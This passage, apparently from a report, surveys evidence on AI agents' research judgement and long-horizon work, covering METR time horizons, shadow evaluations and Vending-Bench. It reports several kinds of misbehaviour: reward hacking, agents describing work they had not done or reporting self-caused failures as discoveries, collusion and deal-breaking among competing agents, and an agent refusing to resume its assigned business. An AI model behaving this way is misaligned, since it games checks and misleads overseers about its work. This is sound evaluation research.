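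Scores on the tasks used to select the winning rewrites will overstate how much the agent improved, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested it on four benchmarks not used in the run, including 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. It did particularly well on a weather-forecasting problem, though the run had included nothing similar. On two of the four benchmarks, including the weather problem, a version from about halfway through the run did better than the final one, so some of the later gains applied only to the tasks used for selection.

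AIDE² is a limited form of recursive self-improvement. It improved only the scaffold and left the underlying language models unchanged, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash powering the agents under test. The human-built agent also ran the outer loop, so progress in the inner loop could not improve the rewriting. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in charge of the outer loop. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy, and repeating them too expensive, to show whether it was better at this than the human-built agent. The test therefore leaves open whether the loop speeds itself up, which is the question that matters most for forecasts of explosive progress.

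### Choosing which experiments to run

A program can score how well an agent predicts which ideas are worth testing, which is part of research judgement. An agent needs this skill when each test takes days of computing, but hardly needs it when a test takes minutes.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, studied it with AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from published papers. On each of 20 problems, an agent has 24 hours with one graphics processor and no starting code. The score is 0 for the worst result by any agent and 1 for the best published result, with a logarithmic scale in between:

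score = (φ(s) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_published) − φ(s_worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_perfect|

Suppose the worst agent is right 50% of the time, the best published method 95%, and a new agent 90%. The new agent scores about 0.70, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the published method. Each halving of the error rate raises the score by the same amount, because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to remove.

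An agent that chose at random among its own proposals averaged 0.684. Foster and colleagues then had it write 15 proposals at each step and had a language model choose between them without running any, which raised the average to 0.711. When the language model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the average rose to 0.729. For comparison, they also ran every proposal and kept the best, without counting the extra computing time against the agent. This reached 0.748, so pilot experiments achieved about 70% of the gain from perfect choice. With either method, the agent needed only about 15 hours to match its earlier 24-hour score. Foster and colleagues used a fairly small open model, and stronger models may choose better.

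These results are evidence that AI can exercise one part of research judgement, choosing between experiments, when somebody has already set the problem and a way to score the outcome. The model then gets regular feedback on its choices, as it does in software engineering. A research director also has to decide which problems are worth studying and notice when a rising score no longer means progress, and a test with a fixed scoring method can't measure either ability.

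### How METR's time horizons have grown

Benchmarks with different tasks and scores are hard to combine into one trend. METR's time horizons put software, machine-learning and security tasks on a common scale. Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025 and later added newer models. In the updated version, the 50% horizon of the best models grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was several times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

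Agents improved partly because they got better at learning from failure. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 out of 31, while the later model o1 did so in 2 out of 32. Giving up too early had become the most common problem and accounted for half of o1's failures, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

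In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It then estimated the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
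| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both suites, progress looks faster when the calculation includes only recent models. The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the suite. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, about twice as fast as on their own tasks over a similar period.

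The revised suite soon became too easy. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, but Planned Obsolescence gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as with earlier models, it was only two or three hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes there that the suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks, it is hard to distinguish a very good model from an even better one. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

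In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. On the revised suite, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three doublings, so the trend across many models is better evidence of progress than any single recent figure.

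Outside checks also support the trend more strongly than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

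METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a new employee or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours could take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be able to do what a newcomer to a laboratory does in a day, but not what one of its senior researchers does in a day.

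### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent can sometimes get a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. On the fine-tuning task, for example, it could save the finished model from an earlier run and write a faster script that only copies that model into place. If the scoring program checks only the time and the final model, the script will look like a huge improvement.

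Reward hacking is common enough to distort results. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on tasks that involved writing faster code for graphics processors. The research agent exploited the scoring in 55% of cases at the start of the AIDE² run and in 32% at the end, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The fall is encouraging because the system had never selected for honesty directly. But a company that left even the improved agent to run experiments would need a way to catch the cheating.

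METR tries to remove such cases before it publishes a time horizon. It runs an agent six times on each task, then uses language models and keyword searches to pick out suspicious attempts among the roughly one thousand runs. Several people check these attempts and correct the scores. METR estimates that a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day. Tests that a program can score save labor partly because nobody looks closely at most of the answers, and they save less as agents get better at finding loopholes.

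An honest solution can also pass every test and still not be good enough to use. In 2025, METR gave 18 real programming jobs from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without further work, including four that had passed all the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, most had poor documentation, and one got part of the central function wrong, which the tests missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, on jobs that took the original programmers 80 minutes on average.

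Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and the sample was small. Reed's more recent SWE-bench figure, a rejection rate of almost half, comes from different projects but suggests that the problem is now smaller, though still present. When people check the results of AI research, a half-hour repair is a minor drawback if the model does the job in minutes. Faults in the code matter much more for full automation, because later experiments depend on earlier code and a system working alone for months would have to notice and repair the faults itself.

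## Tests of research judgement

To judge whether a research question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it, an expert has to read the work or describe what a good result would look like. That takes days, so these tests are fewer and smaller than benchmarks that a program can score. An agent needs both research judgement and long-horizon agency to take an open question through to a finished paper, and its failures give some idea of which it lacks.

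### Two unpublished papers

A developer could test an AI by submitting its paper to a conference, where experts already review submissions. Reviewers have accepted a few such papers. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

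Kirgis and colleagues devised an alternative called a shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent each paper's central question, without the methods or findings, and had it write its own paper. Researchers from each group, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

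One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, which researchers could then measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The alarm has to ignore harmless changes and work before anyone knows whether the predictions were right.

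Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 in model credits, rented graphics processors, its own computer and full access to the web. Each could start subagents, check how much time and money remained, and ask other AI systems to review its drafts. By the original deadline of five days, both agents had produced drafts that their own AI reviewer rejected, so the team gave them a sixth day. People otherwise intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable version.

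The agents did all the engineering unaided. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

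But they rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1, the lowest possible score. The alarm agent had tried a handful of methods for finding warning signs inside the model, found none, and concluded that none existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The personality agent produced one result that interested the authors. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

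### Research skill and staying on course

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. Two are mainly failures of research skill, and the other three would also ruin a long project in another field.

| Failure | What happened | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what counts as good research | Both agents dismissed promising ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data | Research skill |
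| Responding uncreatively to problems | They met criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments | Research skill |
| Not abandoning dead ends | The alarm agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, and did not rethink its approach in the 110 hours left before the first deadline | Long-horizon agency |
| Misjudging time and money | Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent | Long-horizon agency |
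| Drifting from instructions | Both papers broke the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore | Long-horizon agency |

The division isn't clean, because an agent that can't tell a dull result from a good one has little reason to start again. But these agents had plenty of warning. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. It listed those faults among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

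The team had already tried to fix some of the failures that look easy for a supervisor to correct. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too soon, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The team also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, rewrite the scaffold to prevent the mistakes seen in the pilots, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same error the agents had made in their research.

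To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent no longer underspent, but it still mismanaged its budget. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The team still judged that its experiments were too weak and that it had contributed nothing new.

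The logs suggest that agents lack much of the same ability for both automated research and long-horizon autonomy. If research skill were the only thing missing, automated research could be held up by something that an agent running a shop doesn't need.

Two papers are a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true rate, both papers would still have failed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail. The logs are better evidence, because the same mistakes appeared in all five runs, including the pilots.

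The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it can't explain why an agent exceeded the page limit or drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that the standard was too high, since many competent researchers fail to write a paper worthy of NeurIPS in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on such open-ended work. If Redwood Research is right that much of that progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, agents like these could already be very useful.

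### Designing a good test

METR included tasks that call for judgement in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers are well placed to judge whether a design would help because their own job is similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

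It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two statements are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness. A design might be coherent and sensible but add nothing to METR's existing tests. "Borderline" would then mean that the models were close to a minimum standard, not that METR found some of their evaluations borderline useful.

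An evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard without being unfair, and leave no loopholes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested the same skill at Meta by having a model, Muse Spark 1.1, build benchmarks for AI research agents. It revised each benchmark over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted it and criticism from an AI reviewer. Li and colleagues varied how much help it got from people. They then gave the best version of each benchmark to Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in the process:

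| Benchmark | Human help | Opus 5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Do authors' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms? | One sentence of direction | 83.1 |
| Same | Detailed plan and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Can an AI avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | One sentence of direction | 90.7 |
| Same | Detailed plan and selected sources | 84.4 |

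A benchmark on which a model already scores 98 can't measure much further progress. Detailed direction made the first human-directed benchmark considerably harder, but the second only slightly harder. According to the AI reviewer's comments, some tasks in the agent's drafts included their own answers in the supporting files, others were textbook bugs, and one source cited as a book chapter was a copy of a university department's home page. The experiment included only one unaided run, and Muse Spark also served as the reviewer, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how much people add. But like METR's result, it suggests that the agent could build a working benchmark without being able to tell which benchmark was worth building.

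The same weakness appeared earlier in a stronger model. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

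### Telling good ideas from bad

The error-tolerance argument depends on recognising which ideas are worth keeping. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability at Anthropic in *TASTE*, which asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimated that people would agree with the labels 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about which proposal is better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

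The drop from 60% to about 50% doesn't show that newer models are worse. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The original result could be little better than guessing, especially as it was the best of several models' scores. It is clearly below 77%, however, and the rerun gives no sign that newer models are closing the gap. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to use AI to select safety research.

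A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), addresses the problem of graders knowing which work is AI-written. Six models read the literature available in 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers that researchers published in the same areas in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Because this comparison alone would penalise good ideas that nobody else had thought of, experts also reviewed a selection without knowing which proposals came from AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities.

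The blinded result supports Kirgis and colleagues' account of their two agents, which also started with sensible ideas but failed to turn them into good experiments. It makes grader bias a less likely explanation for the low scores, though the graders in *IdeaTaste* reviewed proposals, not finished research.

Models also seem to favour certain kinds of research direction. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and current results and asked which direction to pursue next. When the models' choices differed from the original researchers' plans, they often chose to scale up the existing work or to check whether it applied more generally. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' choices as correct, so this tendency isn't necessarily a mistake. But a laboratory that delegated all its decisions to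 models with this tendency might extend its current ideas and neglect new ones.

AI may be learning to design studies faster than it is learning to choose research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is consistent with *TasteVal* (2026), in which Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when the task was already set.

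### Finished papers and unfinished projects

Two newer benchmarks test more of the research process on more examples. They keep costs down by having people write the standards and an AI apply them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists for *Into the Unknown*, most with ties to American national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. All the work could be done on a computer. About half the projects had no single number to improve, and the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question. In one, it had to find where a standard theory of plasma stops matching detailed simulations.

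Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, with no time limit. A paper succeeded if it was honest, complete and good enough by the scientist's own criteria, all of which the agent knew in advance. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. If the attempts were independent, this result would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 2%. The papers cover only 15 problems, so the uncertainty is greater than that, but the result is much less fragile than one based on two papers.

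The most common obstacle in *Into the Unknown* was the integrity check, which 114 of the 135 papers failed, usually because they described work that the agent hadn't done, contradicted its own records, or didn't match its code. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no invented results in their agents' final papers. Subagents had misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case. The check in *Into the Unknown* was also very strict. A paper failed if it broke any one condition, so some of the 114 may have contained careless discrepancies but no deliberate fabrication.

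Lee and colleagues also noticed that agents judged their own work too leniently, failed to backtrack and reduced the scope of the project without saying so. The first two problems closely match what Kirgis and colleagues saw, in different fields and with more models.

Most researchers ask AI for help with the next step of an ongoing project rather than handing over a whole paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from recruited researchers' real sessions with AI agents. The agent being tested gets the researcher's request, a summary of earlier requests that still apply, and the project's files exactly as they were, including failed attempts and outdated versions. An AI judge then grades its work against a checklist averaging about 16 items per task.

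GPT-6.1 Sol completed every item on 66.2% of tasks, Opus 5.5 on 56.9%, and each of the other five models on less than 40%. Small differences in reliability on each item lead to large differences in these scores. If the items were independent, an agent that satisfied each one 97% of the time would complete 61% of 16-item tasks, while one that satisfied each 92% of the time would complete 26%.

Much of the difficulty came from the project's history. Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when the judge checked only the requested output and general good practice. When it also checked whether they had respected earlier decisions and the existing files, they passed between 28% and 40%. In one task, two agents each repaired a crashed training run. One met all 20 conditions. The other changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and errors, so it no longer used the method the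 researcher was trying to reproduce. An agent that makes such changes unnoticed could invalidate months of work, and its repair would pass a test that checks only whether the program runs.

*ARE-bench* therefore measures part of long-horizon agency directly, although each task covers only one step. It doesn't test whether the agent could have made the earlier decisions itself.

### Whether newer models judge better

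Developers have released several newer models since Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, so the low scores may already be out of date. *Into the Unknown* partly addresses this concern because it included GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, neither of which produced a successful paper. But neither the shadow evaluations nor *Into the Unknown* tested today's strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's public models can also be less capable than the ones it uses internally. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues did not use it as a researcher.

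The clearest improvement is in honest and careful work. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of their 15 papers, Opus 5.5 on four, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own papers, but that wouldn't explain the gain between Claude models. METR's ratings of evaluation design also improved over a year, from clearly below the bar to borderline above it.

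Progress in choosing what to work on is harder to find. The *TASTE* rerun showed no gain, and the newest models in Hall and Myers's test still mostly failed to choose better questions than the political scientist. These tests use different tasks and standards, so nobody can combine their results into a doubling time like the one for METR's software tasks. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. The results so far are consistent with the feedback argument, but too sparse to show how far research judgement is falling behind scored engineering or whether the gap will last.

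## Long open-ended work outside AI research

The agents in the shadow evaluations mismanaged their budgets and kept working on dead ends, and the same faults would ruin a commercial project. Some tests of commercial work expose these faults much more than others. Some give the agent a single assignment that would take a professional a day, while others have it run a business for a simulated year.

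### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good.

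The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the best rate in July 2026 at 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts it at 15.8%, or 38 projects, achieved by Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the necessary software. The newest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client might. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% after the main improvements to time and software, so newer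 models probably account for most of the gain since then.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI agent, which it tuned to match the human verdicts on four earlier models. The agent then estimated an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, nearly three times the human figure, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, more than twice the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents still operate such software poorly. A company that trained its agents on this judge's verdicts could reward fakes, which is the difficulty that the feedback argument predicts for work without a cheap and accurate check.

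The length of these projects doesn't explain why AI fails at them. Freelancers reported spending 29 hours on an average project, yet agents succeed about as often on the longest projects as on the shortest. Agents can't transcribe music, which takes a skilled person little time, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Scores on different tests don't follow task length either. In February 2026 the top scores were 30% on APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and law tasks take experts two hours; 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours; and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham think multimedia projects take people so long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. The Center concluded that METR's time horizon, which works for software, doesn't fit this work. A rising automation rate is therefore good evidence that AI can do more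 kinds of work, but weak evidence that it can stay on course for longer.

### Professional assignments and whole workdays

GDPval covers much more of the economy. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro did so on 74%.

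More recent scores on the public tasks are higher still, but they may overstate the models' abilities. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, lists Grok 4.6 at 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on its own unpublished extension of the benchmark. Opus 5 drops from 85.6% to 62.9%. Fable 5 has the lowest public score of the five models listed, 78.6%, but the highest score on the extension, 65.3%. Harder tasks alone would lower every model's score but would probably change the order less. Some developers may have trained their models on work that closely resembles the public tasks. Mercor has an interest in this explanation because it earns money by supplying AI companies with tasks from experts.

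Clark (2025), in *Import AI 429*, suggested that GDPval could become for the wider economy what SWE-bench had been for coding. Brand and Burnham also compare the two, to show how little of a job each test covers. The agent gets one set of instructions that don't change, and it delivers once. It has no company policies to remember and no colleagues to consult. If agents score highly, Brand and Burnham expect professionals to delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results.

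Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. In the first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher gave agents three real tasks, and they failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on an expanded set of tasks, but that a manager would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

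In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two new ones, met the standard for employees. That result slightly understates progress, because Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the set. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for AI.

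ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, comes closer to a whole job because the agent's responsibilities change during the day and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. With only 56 simulated days, the margin of error on the top score is about 12 percentage points either way. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares such tests, notes that the simulated people follow scripts written by the benchmark's designers. Scripts make the results easier to repeat, but real colleagues are less predictable.

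### Operating a computer

Most office work requires ordinary software, and OSWorld separately tests whether agents can use it. The agent looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard to complete a task, such as correcting a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result. When the original version came out in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed about 12%.

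Developers now report results on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. The tasks differ from those behind the 2024 human score, so Astra's nearly identical score doesn't show that AI has reached human level. An agent must be able to use a computer to run a shop, but each OSWorld task starts afresh, so the agent never has to deal with a mistake it made the week before.

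### Running a business for a year

In Vending-Bench, which the safety-testing company Andon Labs released in early 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the first models tested, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. One person who tried it in a single five-hour session finished with $844.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that followed, which simulates a full year with suppliers who try to cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, averaged $5,478, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached $7,204 in 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly nine times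 Sonnet 4.6's balance. That estimate is a calculation of what good decisions could earn, whereas the $844 came from a person new to the task, whom current models would easily beat.

The best models now keep using their tools properly for the whole simulated year, and they negotiate low prices. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from business sense, such as working out which products and prices would earn the most.

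Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version with several agents competing on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competitors affect both prices and sales, so this result isn't comparable with the solo scores. The agents could email one another under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Unlike a static set of tasks, this market requires an agent to respond to rivals whose behaviour changes.

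### How an agent loses the thread

Andon Labs described one failed run of the original Vending-Bench, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock and believed it had arrived while it was still on its way. The agent tried to fill the machine and got an error. It could have checked its inbox or waited a day, but it concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it, which the simulation doesn't allow. The machine's $2 daily fee continued, so the agent concluded that somebody was stealing from a closed business. It tried to report the theft to the FBI and refused to go back to running the machine.

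Only the first mistake was about the facts of the business, and it was small. Each later step made some sense if the earlier ones were right. Astra made a similar mistake at Epoch AI when it misread its own output limit and built a conclusion on a fault it had caused. An agent recovers from this sort of error only if it questions a belief it has already started to act on.

Limited memory makes that harder. A Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments). Its context window holds only 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of that, and the software removes old material as new material arrives. The agent can recall in November what a supplier promised in March only if it wrote a note and thinks to look for it. But in the original test, Andon Labs found no clear link between when the window filled up and when agents broke down, so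 a bigger window alone would probably not have prevented these failures.

An experienced shopkeeper also gets better at the job, which requires more than a record of past events. Epoch AI built EBR-bench around a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to do so. An agent that doesn't learn from experience will run a shop about as well in its seventh month as in its first.

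### People who want something else

Most benchmarks leave out the difficulty of dealing with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff asked for discounts over Slack, and the agent kept agreeing. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, the agent announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it started again within days. It also sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better cost-tracking tools, the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks.

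A newspaper tried something similar with a kiosk in its offices and a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second agent didn't prevent this. Journalists testing an AI have more reason than typical customers to see what they can talk it into, but real businesses also deal with some people who want to take advantage of them.

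Even these deployments left part of the work to people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The agents could pay Andon Labs' staff to do physical work, such as restocking the machines, and to help with orders.

Even honest customers often don't say everything they want. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had agents build software for a simulated business user who described the job broadly and gave details only when asked. Opus 5, the best model, uncovered 65% of the requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. That is one commentator's impression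 of a new model, but Epoch AI's failed work tasks support it. An agent with perfect memory would still do badly over six months if it misunderstood the job at the start.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and never recovers from one. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the chance becomes

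p = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent repairs 90% of its errors (r = 90%), it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. That still isn't enough for very long work. If a single unrepaired error were fatal, an agent could make only one in about 4,300 steps to have an even chance of completing 3,000 steps, the lower end of the range for a Vending-Bench 2 run.

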